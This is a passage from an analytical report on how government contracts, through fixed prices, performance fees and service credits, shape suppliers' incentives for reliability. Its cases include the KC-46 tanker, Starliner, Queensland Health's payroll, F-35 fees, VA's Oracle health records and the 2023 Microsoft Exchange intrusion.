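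The Air Force had ways to put pressure on Boeing before then. GAO found that in 2019 the Air Force was withholding 20 percent of the payment for each tanker until Boeing fixed the faults. In April 2020, however, it released $882 million of that money to help the company through the pandemic. It also kept ordering tankers. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* that by November 2026 Boeing had delivered 116 tankers and the Air Force had just placed its last order under the 2011 contract, for 15 more at $2.81 billion. The Air Force needed to replace planes that were on average about 60 years old, and refusing to buy flawed tankers would have delayed that.

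The Air Force has another chance to get the problems fixed, because it has promised not to commit money to the 75 extra tankers until Boeing deals with the five most serious deficiencies still open. It is unclear how strict this condition is. Trevithick reports that Boeing must finish developing the new vision system first, but an official quoted in Defense Daily's *Mitigation Or Fix Of Five Cat 1 KC-46A Deficiencies Needed* asked only for "a definitive path" to resolving the problems, which would be much easier to produce than a working vision system.

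The fixed price partly protected the government's budget. The contract's terms, including a clause requiring Boeing to correct deficiencies, had protected the government from some cost increases, so in 2019 GAO recommended them to other programs. The Air Force still expected to spend more than $300 million of its own on fixes, largely because the boom was too stiff for the A-10, a slow attack jet. Boeing had built the boom to a standard that the Air Force had accepted, so making it more flexible counted as a new requirement, which the Air Force had to pay for.

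The Air Force could also take back some of the risk through its own decisions. In 2022 GAO warned that the Air Force was about to approve the design of the new vision system, and accept financial responsibility for it, without first testing a prototype in realistic conditions. GAO recommended such a test, but the Air Force disagreed. If a buyer approves a design that later proves faulty, the supplier can argue that it built what the buyer approved.

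The Air Force also suffered harm that no contract price covers. Boeing was supposed to deliver 18 finished tankers by August 2017, but it delivered the first in 2019. Congress restricted the retirement of older tankers in the meantime, and for years crews used the KC-46 mostly for training. Boeing did not have to pay for most of that harm, so even a supplier that pays all repair costs may do less to prevent failures than the public would want.

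### Two spacecraft under the same program

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX at fixed prices to do the same job, carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion. Each company had to develop a spacecraft, show that it was safe and then fly up to six missions. NASA paid them as they reached agreed milestones.

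Boeing's Starliner spacecraft first flew in December 2019 with nobody on board. A software error set its clock about 11 hours wrong, so the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong time, used too much fuel and could not reach the International Space Station. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second error that could have made the capsule collide with its service module, the section it discards before landing. They corrected the software only hours before the capsule returned.

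Boeing had tested the software in sections instead of simulating the flight continuously from launch to docking. In 2020, Boeing's program manager acknowledged that a longer simulation would have revealed the clock error, but denied that the company had skipped it to save money. The denial is plausible, because a company that understood the risk would have run the test for financial reasons alone. The simulation would have taken about a day, while Boeing set aside $410 million after the failure, mainly to repeat the flight at its own expense.

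Starliner had more problems on its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, when several thrusters failed and helium leaked from the propulsion system. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. By then Boeing had lost about $2 billion on the program.

SpaceX also had a serious failure when one of its Crew Dragon capsules exploded during a ground test in April 2019, with nobody inside. SpaceX traced the explosion to a leaking valve, changed the design and carried its first astronauts to the station in May 2020. It has flown crews there regularly since. SpaceX did this for much less money than NASA had offered Boeing, so a fixed price does not rule out good engineering. But SpaceX also had a head start, because it had been flying a cargo version of the capsule to the station since 2012.

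Both contracts had fixed prices, so the contract type cannot explain why SpaceX did so much better than Boeing. One difference was oversight. NASA's program manager said in 2020 that the agency had watched SpaceX more closely because its methods were unfamiliar, and had not looked closely enough at Boeing's software. NASA's investigation of Boeing's 2024 flight, published in February 2026, found problems with leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. A fixed price may tempt a buyer to supervise less because the supplier pays for overruns, but a failure would still have endangered NASA's astronauts.

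The program also shows how a supplier can raise a fixed price without changing the product. In 2019 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than the contract's fixed prices, to avoid a possible gap in flights to the station. The inspector general thought much of this was unnecessary and noted that NASA had not given SpaceX the same chance to offer a solution. NASA had more choices than most buyers because it was paying two companies, whereas the Air Force had no second company building new tankers. When Starliner failed in 2024, NASA still had a way to bring its astronauts home.

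### How changes reopened a fixed price in Queensland

The fixed price for custom software often changes after the contract is signed. In 2007 the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM to modernize its payroll systems. The most urgent job was an interim system for the health department, Queensland Health, because the supplier of its old software was ending support. IBM agreed to deliver the interim system for about A$6.2 million.

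Queensland Health had nearly 80,000 employees, many of whom worked irregular shifts under complicated pay agreements. A later public inquiry, led by the former judge Richard Chesterman, found that the state had never properly settled what the payroll system needed to do. As the missing requirements emerged, IBM asked for contract changes that could raise the price or postpone the deadline. IBM eventually put its fees at A$25.7 million, about four times the original price.

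The system went into use in March 2010, well over a year late, although officials knew it still had defects. It paid many nurses, doctors and other staff too little, too much or nothing. The state later estimated that running and repairing the payroll would cost A$1.2 billion over several years. Much of that was the ordinary cost of running a payroll for so many people, so only part of the sum was due to the failure.

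A fixed price transfers risk to the supplier only for the work the contract describes. As in the claims system example, a vague specification made it easier for IBM to treat problems as missing requirements. IBM blamed the state for not committing to a fixed scope. The inquiry criticized IBM too, but largely agreed that the state had managed the project badly.

Queensland worried that IBM might stop helping with the broken payroll, so in 2010 it signed a settlement that released the company from most claims. When the state sued IBM after the inquiry, the court held that the settlement barred the suit. The contract gave the state a fixed price and a right to damages, but the state depended on IBM too much to enforce them.

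The 2026 US order could create more contracts like this one if agencies set prices before they understand the work. Suppose an agency switches the $100 million claims system from cost reimbursement to a fixed price but leaves a quarter of the requirements undecided. The supplier bears the risk on the settled requirements, but it can charge for the rest through change orders, without competing bids. For a fixed price to work, the agency has to spend more time and money on the specification first, or buy the system in pieces small enough to describe.

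### Two studies with opposite results

Individual failures attract attention, so they are a poor guide to how fixed prices work on average. Studies of many software projects could be a better guide, but the results of two such studies conflict. In a 2010 study of software outsourced to another country, Anandasivam Gopal and Balaji Koka linked fixed-price contracts to higher quality than time-and-materials contracts, under which the client pays for each hour of work. In 2017, Magne Jørgensen, Parastoo Mohagheghi and Stein Grimstad linked fixed prices to more project failures.

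The investment condition predicts Gopal and Koka's result, because suppliers earn money from rework when they bill by the hour and lose money on it when the price is fixed. Commercial contracts often strengthen this effect by also requiring the supplier to fix defects for some months after delivery.

A client that insists on a fixed price may also choose the lowest bidder, which could help explain the second result. The lowest bidder is often the company that has most underestimated the work. Once it starts losing money, it has a reason to assign its best programmers elsewhere, argue about every requirement or abandon the project. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish between direct and indirect connections. The contract may matter less than how clients that use it tend to choose and supervise suppliers.

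However, clients do not choose the type of contract at random, and this alone could produce either result. The table shows 200 invented projects, half simple and half difficult, in which the type of contract has no effect on whether a project fails.

| | Chance of failure | Fixed-price projects | Hourly projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Difficult | 40% | 20 | 80 |
| Expected failures | | 16 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

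Fixed-price projects look more than twice as safe here only because clients used fixed prices for the simple projects. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) directs contracting officers to do much the same.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppthe projects differ in the client's experience instead of their difficulty, and that those run by experienced clients fail as often as the simple ones did, and those run by inexperienced clients as often as the difficult ones. Experienced clients may be comfortable paying by the hour because they can tell whether the programmers are doing good work, while inexperienced ones may want the apparent safety of a fixed price. If 80 of the 100 experienced clients pay by the hour and 80 of the 100 inexperienced ones choose a fixed price, 16 percent of hourly contracts fail and 34 percent of fixed-price ones do, even though the type of contract still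 has no effect.

Researchers can compare projects of similar size and difficulty, but they can only adjust for factors in their data, which rarely include a client's ability to judge software. The most convincing study would randomly assign contract types to similar projects, but few agencies would accept that for important systems.

Both studies could also be right, because quality and failure are different outcomes. A fixed price might lead suppliers to deliver software with fewer defects when a project goes well, but make them more likely to abandon the project or deliver too little when it goes badly. Anyone who measured defects only in finished software would see the benefit and miss the harm. The net benefit to an agency would depend on how likely the project is to go badly, which is another reason to reserve fixed prices for work that both sides understand.

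The Defense Department is well placed to study this because it signs thousands of contracts and records their costs. But GAO found in 2021 that the department had increased its use of fixed-price incentive contracts for major weapons without assessing whether they had improved outcomes. The 2026 order alone will not provide that evidence. Twice a year, agencies must tell the budget office how many large contracts without a fixed price they have approved, what they are worth and why they were necessary, but they do not have to report whether the systems they bought at fixed prices worked.

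## Does payment for results reward reliability?

A performance-based contract pays for measured results, so a failure interrupts the supplier's income. This gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures even if the buyer cannot judge the quality of its work. The best evidence that this improves reliability comes from commercial airlines. US agencies have also for decades offered extra fees for good results, but they have often paid them when the results were poor.

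### Paying for flying hours

Rolls-Royce maintains the engines it sells to airlines under two types of contract. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labor whenever an engine needs work. Under a performance-based contract, which Rolls-Royce calls "Power by the Hour", the airline pays a fee for each hour it flies, with a guaranteed minimum, and does not pay separately for repairs.

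A time-and-materials supplier earns money from repairs, as does a software company that bills by the hour. A supplier paid by the flying hour bears the whole repair cost and can also lose fees while the engine is in the shop. Suppose the fee is $300 an hour and the airline would have flown the engine ten hours a day. A major shop visit takes about five weeks, so unless the airline has a spare engine, Rolls-Royce loses up to $105,000 in fees on top of the repair cost.

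*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen, Netessine and colleagues, 2012) used Rolls-Royce's records and found that engines were 25 to 40 percent more reliable under performance-based contracts than under time-and-materials contracts.

A 2009 draft of the study covers 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers, between July 2002 and July 2007. About 79 percent of the engines had performance-based contracts. The researchers measured reliability by the average number of flying hours before an engine had to be taken off the aircraft for repair or maintenance.

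A simple comparison gives the opposite result. Engines with performance-based contracts averaged 3,369 hours between removals, compared with 3,712 for those with time-and-materials contracts. Adjusting for the age and model of each engine narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

Like the software clients, however, the airlines had chosen their own contracts. An airline that expects to work its engines hard has more reason to want a predictable hourly price. Suppose half of all engines get hard use and would last 3,000 hours between removals, the other half would last 4,500, and hourly payment adds 700 hours to either figure. If 80 percent of the hard-worked engines and 20 percent of the others have hourly contracts, the engines with hourly contracts will average 4,000 hours and the rest 4,200, so the contracts will appear to reduce reliability even though they improve it for every engine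 they cover.

The researchers dealt with this by estimating two equations together. One predicts which contract an engine has, based on its model and the size of the airline's fleet, because larger airlines were more likely to choose hourly payment. The other predicts reliability:

hours between removals = effect of age and model + δ × (1 if paid by the hour, 0 if not) + unexplained part.

Here δ is the effect of the contract. The method allows the unexplained parts of an engine's reliability and the airline's choice of contract to be correlated. In the draft that correlation was about −0.46, so airlines that were more inclined to choose hourly payment for unexplained reasons tended to have less reliable engines. With this correction, δ was 790 hours, about 21 percent of the time-and-materials average.

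The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Engines owned by the same airline probably have similar records, and after adjusting for that, the draft's 90 percent confidence interval for δ runs from 32 to 1,548 hours. The draft's estimate of the improvement was 10 to 25 percent, well below the published figure, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

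The method also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. If large airlines look after their engines better, the contract's estimated effect would include some of the effect of that better care. The draft's data also leave out engines that stayed on the aircraft for all five years, and they don't show how any airline's engines performed before and after it changed contracts. Rolls-Royce supplied the data and helped fund the research.

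The published study found signs of two kinds of prevention under performance-based contracts: more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care during each maintenance visit. The draft's measure counts scheduled removals against an engine just as it does failures, so extra maintenance can improve the figure only if it prevents more removals than it adds.

Airline engines suit this kind of contract unusually well. Flying hours are easy to count and close to what the airline wants, and the hourly fee is the supplier's main payment for the work, so poor reliability directly reduces its income. *Reliability or Inventory?* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) found, in a theoretical model, that paying for uptime works better when the supplier owns more of the spare parts. A supplier can keep machines running either by making them more reliable or by stocking more spares, and it will favour spares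 if somebody else buys them. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2010) also found that when breakdowns are rare, keeping repair crews and equipment ready is very expensive for a supplier because they are idle most of the time.

### Award fees for satisfactory work

Government contracts more often pay for results through a fee on top of the supplier's other payments. In December 2005, GAO estimated that the Defense Department had paid $8 billion in award fees on contracts active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003, regardless of how the programs turned out. The typical contractor received about 90 percent of the available award fee.

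The Joint Strike Fighter program, now called the F-35, paid its contractors the entire available award fee, about $494 million, although its estimated development cost had risen by about $10 billion.

Award fees were supposed to encourage excellent work, but GAO found that on most contracts officials paid a large part of the fee for work they rated only satisfactory. On about half the contracts, officials also gave suppliers a second chance to earn fees they had missed, a practice called rollover. Many officials judged suppliers on criteria such as how responsive their managers were, which was a poor indicator of whether a weapon would work or arrive on time.

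Paying suppliers most of a fee for satisfactory work weakens their incentive to do better. Suppose a supplier can earn a fee of up to $10 million and gets $8 million for satisfactory work. Excellent work then earns at most $2 million more. If the supplier expects to recover half of any missed fee later, the reward for excellence falls to $1 million, which is what the rehearsal costs in the claims system example.

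The Defense Department tightened its guidance in 2006 and 2007, and Congress then required government-wide rules. In 2009 the council that maintains the FAR banned rollover of award fees. It also capped the fee for satisfactory work at half the available amount and barred award fees for unsatisfactory work. A supplier with a $10 million fee pool could now earn at most $5 million for satisfactory work and at least $9.1 million for excellent work. GAO found the same year that the new guidance had improved the department's practices and would save about $450 million on eight programs, but that officials applied it inconsistently.

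The rules still leave the rating to officials, so a ban on second chances to earn a fee does not help if they award nearly all of it the first time. In 2018 NASA's inspector general examined Boeing's contract for the main stages of the Space Launch System, NASA's new Moon rocket. The work was years late and far over budget, yet NASA had rated Boeing "very good" or "excellent" in every period and paid it $323 million, or 90 percent of the available fees. The inspector general questioned nearly $64 million of those fees.

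Incentive fees follow a formula, so they should be harder to inflate. But a formula rewards reliability only if the buyer sets a demanding target, measures the result honestly and keeps the terms unchanged when the supplier misses the target. The F-35 program has had trouble with all three.

### Late F-35s and redirected fees

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and its allies. The US plans to buy 2,470 of them, and the Defense Department expects the program to cost more than $2 trillion over its 77-year life, mostly to operate and maintain the aircraft. Lockheed earns a base profit on each aircraft and can earn further fees for meeting targets such as on-time delivery.

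In 2024 Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft, all of them late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 the year before. The main cause was Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new hardware and software. The new central processor's design was immature, and its supplier delivered it late and with faults as a result. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and it had trouble with the radar and cockpit displays. Shortages of other parts added to the delays.

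Under the contract for many of the aircraft delivered between 2021 and 2024, Lockheed could earn part of the on-time fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, though the fee shrank with each day of delay. A sensible argument for reducing the fee gradually is that a supplier that loses all of it on the first day has no further reason to hurry. But after 60 days this fee gave Lockheed no reason to hurry either, and the average aircraft delivered in 2024 was almost six months past that point.

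The next contract, which covers production lots 15 to 17, was even more lenient. It originally let Lockheed earn the full fee for aircraft up to 15 days late and part of the fee for aircraft up to 75 days late. Even so, the Defense Contract Management Agency predicted that Lockheed would miss the vast majority of the fee because of TR-3.

The program office, which manages the F-35 for all its users, changed the contract so that Lockheed could earn some of the fee in other ways, although the office could have kept the money. It redirected over $100 million to increasing the capacity of Lockheed's software laboratories, and another $100 million or more to repairs, TR-3 hardware, a new set of sensors and test stands, which are special tools for improving production.

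Some of this spending went toward prevention. Better laboratories and test stands can catch faults before delivery, and the program office believed it was addressing the causes of the delays. Lockheed also had to do work for the redirected fees, so they were worth less to it than the original fees, which would have been almost pure profit.

But the government paid for improvements that Lockheed might otherwise have had to fund itself to meet its delivery dates. The change also affects what suppliers expect. If a company thinks there is an even chance that the buyer will redirect a missed $100 million fee to work the company needs to do anyway, it expects to lose about $50 million by missing the target. The 2009 ban on second chances didn't cover these fees because it applies to award fees, and these were incentive fees.

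The engine maker Pratt & Whitney's contract did penalize lateness. In 2024, the company delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days. Across three production lots, the penalties cut its fees by more than $10 million, but it still earned tens of millions of dollars because its engines did well on quality tests and it kept assembly time down.

GAO fairly criticizes this fee as ineffective at getting engines delivered on time. But a fee for passing quality tests may be worth having for reliability even when deliveries are late. A buyer that puts several goals into one fee has to decide how much lateness it will accept in return for quality. Lockheed's contract for lots 13 and 14 also offered fees for having fewer defects within 90 days of delivery, which directly rewards prevention. But defects often take longer than 90 days to appear, and Lockheed has a long list of older defects.

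GAO asked the Defense Department to rethink how it uses fees in future production contracts. The department agreed and said it would continue to evaluate them, but did not name any new steps.

### Accepting aircraft that could not fight

While the TR-3 software was unfinished, the US military refused to accept the new aircraft, and Lockheed parked them at its own sites. More than 100 were parked close together, and officials worried that one accident could damage several. In July 2024 the program began accepting them provisionally for training, although they could not fly combat missions. By May 2025 it had accepted 174.

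The program withholds about $5 million for each of these aircraft, which would total about $870 million across all 174. It releases the money in portions as Lockheed meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work. An F-35 costs roughly $80 million or more, so the government was paying well over 90 percent of the price of an aircraft that could not fight. By comparison, the Air Force had held back 20 percent on each KC-46 tanker.

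Withheld money also puts less pressure on a supplier than a penalty of the same size. If Lockheed expects to receive the $5 million eventually, a year's delay costs it only the interest, which at 8 percent is $400,000 per aircraft. The military loses a year of combat use from an aircraft it has mostly paid for.

The program also accepts aircraft with smaller deviations from the contract's specifications. Lockheed files a request for each type of deviation, and every production lot has had deviations. As of March 2025, 475 of the 830 were still open, including some from 15 years earlier. In some cases, parts cracked or corroded early, came loose, or would not last the required 8,000 flying hours.

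Program officials attributed many of the deviations to the decision to start building the F-35 before finishing its development and testing. As a result, tests were likely to reveal faults in aircraft the military already owned. The government therefore shares the blame, and it pays for at least some of the repairs. In June 2025 the program requested over $283 million, partly to correct defects linked to these deviations.

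Officials told GAO that most of the deviations were low-risk and that all had plans for correction, but they could not provide data to support this. Their database did not record the risk, cost or deadline for any repair, and those details were spread across hundreds of documents. Without them, it would be hard to design a fee that rewards Lockheed for fixing the most serious faults first, let alone for preventing new ones.

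### Adjusting the readiness rate

Lockheed also helps maintain the F-35 and supplies its spare parts. The program office pays for much of this work under separate contracts, and some have included fees based on how often the aircraft are ready to fly. When the office announced the contract for 2021 to 2023, it said the contract's fee structure "drives improvements to performance", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

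The US F-35 fleet's performance got worse. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), its aircraft could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 percent in 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions, called the full mission capable rate, fell from 38 to 25 percent. Part of the 2025 drop came from the decision to accept unfinished aircraft, which counted as unready as soon as they joined the fleet.

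From 2020 to 2023 the program office paid Lockheed over $114 million of the roughly $269 million available in fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts. Lockheed could earn 40 or 50 percent of the readiness fee by reaching a minimum rate well below what the military required.

The program office based payments on adjusted rates. Every quarter it met Lockheed to adjust the raw rates for problems that Lockheed had not caused, such as a squadron postponing maintenance or damaging a part, using a list of acceptable reasons in the contract. As a simplified example, suppose 30 of 100 aircraft are fully ready, and 10 of the others are out of action because of the military's own delays. Excluding those 10 raises the rate from 30 to 33 percent. If the fee increases at 32 percent, Lockheed earns more even though no additional aircraft can fly.

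The adjustments moved the readiness rate into a higher fee band in 19 of 39 performance periods. The table gives GAO's estimates of the effect of these adjustments, along with similar ones to the supply measures.

| Fee, 2020–2023 | Paid after adjustment | Estimated payment on raw rates |
|---|---|---|
| Full mission capable rate | Over $55m | $30m |
| Supply of parts | Over $59m | $30m |

GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so it would be wrong to treat the difference as money Lockheed did not deserve. Fees that depend on luck or on the buyer's mistakes are also poor incentives, because a supplier can do everything right and earn nothing. Airlines that pay Rolls-Royce by the flying hour avoid most of this argument because the two sides only have to count the hours.

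Yet the adjustments take a lot of judgment, and both sides may prefer generous ones. Lockheed gets a larger fee, and the program office avoids a dispute with a company it cannot replace. Commanders care about how many aircraft can fly, and they can learn little about that from the adjusted rate. If a fee excludes most of the causes of poor performance, it can be fair to the supplier and still do little for the buyer.

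Many of those causes were the government's responsibility. In 2024 the program office concluded that the military had bought too few spare parts and spent too little on repair facilities because it had put buying aircraft first. A fee could not have led Lockheed to supply parts that nobody had ordered. The office estimates that it needs $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031, including $7.3 billion for spare parts and repair materials.

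The F-35 program also differs from Kim and colleagues' recommendation on who should own the spares. The US government owns F-35 parts until someone installs them on an aircraft, and the Defense Department can't fully account for them. Because the government owns the spares, it pays for the extra ones mechanics need when parts wear out early. Lockheed bears little of that cost unless the contract requires it to.

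### Why the program office set low targets

Program officials gave GAO several reasons for setting targets below what the military needed. Lockheed has a lot of leverage in negotiations, and the military's requirements are higher than suppliers consider possible. The US services and foreign buyers also want different levels of readiness, but the contract needs a single target. Officials also had to balance tougher terms against signing a contract on time.

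Some of this is convincing, because a fee has no effect if the supplier has no chance of reaching the target. When the full mission capable rate is 25 percent, a fee that starts at the Navy's minimum of 58 percent would give Lockheed little reason to raise the rate to 30 percent. It would be better to pay for each percentage point of improvement over the current rate and to raise the starting point every year. The 2021 contract was supposed to reward yearly improvement, but Lockheed could still reach higher fee bands through adjustments while the underlying rate stagnated or fell.

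Much of Lockheed's leverage comes from lock-in. Military mechanics cannot make some repairs, including corrosion repairs, without contractors' help because the government lacks the technical data. GAO has warned about this since 2014. The government could have negotiated for the data more easily early in the program, when it had more bargaining power.

For 2024, the program office dropped the readiness fee and kept only a measure of how well the stock of parts at each base met demand. It set the target at 77 percent, although the previous contract's targets were 80 to 82 percent and the actual rate at the end of 2023 was already 76 percent. Lockheed earned just over $3 million. Officials said the fee was meant partly to keep Lockheed engaged in negotiations for the next contract, and that it was insignificant beside a contract worth about $1.6 billion. A fee that small, about 0.2 percent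 of the contract's value, is unlikely to change what a supplier does.

In an audit of the 2024 contract published in December 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the program office had not adequately overseen Lockheed's performance and that the contract had no measurable readiness requirement. The inspector general recommended that future contracts include measures that support the military's needs, or that the program office obtain a waiver from each service. The department disagreed. It considered the measures in its 2025–2028 contract the most suitable and said it could not change that contract without lengthy negotiations.

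The current contract pays Lockheed for reducing the share of aircraft that cannot perform all their missions because they lack parts. Lockheed can earn fees when that share is between 24 and 38 percent, while the program office's goal is 15 percent. Officials chose a supply measure because Lockheed has more control over parts than over overall readiness. They say the contract is only one way of reaching the goal.

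This makes the fee fairer but narrows what it rewards. Lockheed also plans and manages much of the F-35's maintenance, and the contract has no fee for doing that well, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that this work may suffer. The parts measure also still depends on the government. If the government buys fewer spares than planned, the two sides can adjust the result again.

The program office's records would make it hard to find out whether any of these fees worked. The office calculated some payments for 2021 to 2023 with a formula that differed from the one in the contract, and it never documented the change. As a result, the government paid an estimated $3.7 million less than the contract required. Officials gave GAO three versions of the spreadsheet, and some of their databases contained errors.

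GAO suggested adding penalties, raising the thresholds or dropping the fees. Dropping them would save money but would not give Lockheed a reason to improve. Better performance seems possible within the same program. Pratt & Whitney, which maintains the engines under separate contracts, has met its targets since 2022, after responding to problems that GAO had identified. Its fees may not have caused the improvement, since the company and the program office also changed how they worked.

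### Service credits for veterans' health records

Software buyers usually measure reliability by uptime, the share of time a system is running. Many contracts give the buyer a service credit, a reduction in the bill, when uptime falls below a set level. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) strengthened these terms after serious problems with its new health record system.

In 2018 VA hired Cerner, a medical software company, to replace its old system under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, started using the new system in October 2020. When Oracle bought Cerner in 2022, the system was in use at five sites, and doctors and nurses were complaining about crashes, missing information and slow screens.

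One especially dangerous fault sent clinicians' orders for tests, referrals and other care to an "unknown queue" when the software could not match them to a destination. The software did not warn the clinicians, and Cerner had not told the hospital's staff that the queue existed. VA's inspector general reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue. VA's own review found that this had harmed patients in 149 cases, two of them seriously.

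VA stopped introducing the system at new hospitals in April 2023 and renegotiated the contract in May. It replaced the contract's second five-year term with five one-year terms so that it could renegotiate or leave every year. The new version also included 28 performance measures and larger credits if Oracle missed them. The measures covered complete outages, failures of individual functions, slow performance, the time taken to resolve requests for help, and data exchange with other systems.

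These terms give Oracle a better reason to prevent crashes, and VA officials have since reported fewer outages. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the credits, because VA stopped adding hospitals just before the terms took effect, apart from one near Chicago that it runs jointly with the Defense Department. A system with a stable number of users is easier to keep running, and VA and Oracle spent the pause fixing known faults. In September 2024 the inspector general reported more than 800 major performance incidents between October 2020 and March 2024, and called for stronger controls to prevent and manage them.

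Uptime is also a poor measure of patient safety. The system was running while orders disappeared into the unknown queue, so its performance would have looked good under a contract that measured only outages. Such a contract would also have missed a scheduling fault in Columbus, Ohio. After a patient there missed a mental health appointment in 2022, the fault meant that staff did not get the usual prompt to contact the patient and reschedule. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later. The inspector general concluded in March 2024 that the fault and inadequate mental health care had both contributed to the death.

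Another report that month found that the new system had sent inaccurate medication data to a database that VA's other hospitals use to check for allergies and dangerous drug combinations. This could affect about 250,000 veterans. VA and Oracle had known about the problem for some time but had not fully fixed it.

VA could also measure these failures, for example by counting orders that never reach their destination, but somebody has to know about a fault before measuring it. Hospital staff learned about the unknown queue only after it had lost orders. A fee per incident could also discourage the supplier from reporting incidents. For rare and serious harms, VA probably gets more from testing the software with clinicians before each launch than from adding another measure to the existing 28.

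The one-year terms may put more pressure on Oracle than the credits do, since Oracle could lose years of future revenue instead of a small part of one bill. But the threat of not renewing is believable only if VA can afford to leave. VA renewed the contract after the first year, and in March 2025 it announced plans to bring the system to 13 more sites in 2026. Each hospital that switches to Oracle's system makes leaving more expensive.

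## What happens when agencies buy commercial software by subscription?

VA could negotiate 28 performance measures because Oracle was adapting a system for one very large customer. An agency that subscribes to commercial software, such as email, usually gets the same product as thousands of other customers, on terms the seller wrote. The seller runs much of the software on its own computers and limits how much it will pay if something goes wrong. AI companies usually sell access to their models in a similar way, so these subscriptions are the closest precedent for how governments buy AI.

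Subscriptions remove one source of argument, because the seller normally corrects its code at no extra charge for as long as the customer subscribes. It therefore rarely matters whether a careful inspection would have found the fault at delivery. One correction also reaches every customer. But when hackers exploit a fault, rewriting the code may be a small part of the cost. Customers still have to find out what the hackers took, clean up their systems and warn the people affected.

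### What the seller promises

Microsoft's standard customer agreement is typical. Microsoft warrants that an online service will meet its service-level agreement, which for email mainly requires 99.9 percent availability. If the service falls short, the customer can claim a service credit. Microsoft disclaims other warranties, including any implied promise that the product suits a particular purpose. It accepts no liability for indirect losses, such as lost business, and caps its liability for most other claims at what the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident.

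Suppose 100 agencies each pay a seller $2 million a year. The seller could spend $20 million to remove a 5 percent chance of an intrusion that would cost each agency $10 million, or $1 billion in all. That would save the agencies $50 million on average, well over the $20 million spent. But because the seller's liability is capped at a year's fees, it would owe at most $200 million after an intrusion. The improvement would therefore save the seller at most $10 million on average, so it would lose money by making it. In practice the seller would probably owe much less than the cap, because an agency would first have to show that the seller broke a promise, and the main promise is about availability.

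There are good reasons to cap the seller's liability. Without a cap, a single fault in a product with thousands of customers could bankrupt the seller, and sellers would charge more to cover that risk. Customers also control part of the risk through their passwords, settings and backups, and might take less care if the seller paid for everything.

Federal rules change some of these terms, but an agency that buys a carelessly made product from an honest seller is still in roughly the same position as any other customer. Under the FAR, agencies generally accept the license a company offers the public, unless it conflicts with federal law or their own needs. The standard clause for commercial purchases adds a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose the contract describes, but it excludes consequential damages from defects in accepted products unless an express warranty provides for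 them. Where sellers customarily limit the implied warranties, contracting officers can instead accept an express promise to repair or replace defective products. Federal terms also stop a seller from making an agency cover the seller's legal losses, and a liability cap does not protect a seller that commits fraud.

### How a stolen key opened government email

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into accounts at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. In all, they reached 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*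 (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the Department of Homeland Security.

When someone signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that the mail system checks before it opens a mailbox. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for government mailboxes, but Microsoft had not properly updated the software that distinguished consumer keys from business ones. As a result, the hackers could read almost any Exchange Online account.

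Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It had automated the replacement of old keys in its business system but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old.

The Board does not link this decision to Microsoft's contracts. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that a company would stop replacing keys if it owed its customers credits for outages and nothing for old keys. The intrusion would not have earned customers a credit under a promise to keep the service available, because the email service kept running.

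The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The best evidence for this is the Board's comparison with other companies. After a wave of attacks in 2009, Google redesigned its sign-in system to record as many tokens as possible when it issues them, so that it can recognize a forgery. Amazon and Oracle used other methods that make stolen credentials harder to exploit. The Board relied on the companies' own accounts of their systems, but it found each practice it recommended in use at one or more major providers. Each was therefore technically possible, and at least one competitor had thought it worth paying for.

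Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence of such a file but didn't correct the post until March 2024. Until then, customers had to rely on that post to judge whether the service was safe. A subscriber usually sees only what the seller chooses to show, whereas the Air Force could read Raytheon's defect records on OCX.

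Independent reviews do not always fill this gap. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that the federal program for vetting cloud services approved another Microsoft product even though the program's reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between its servers.

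### Paying extra for the logs

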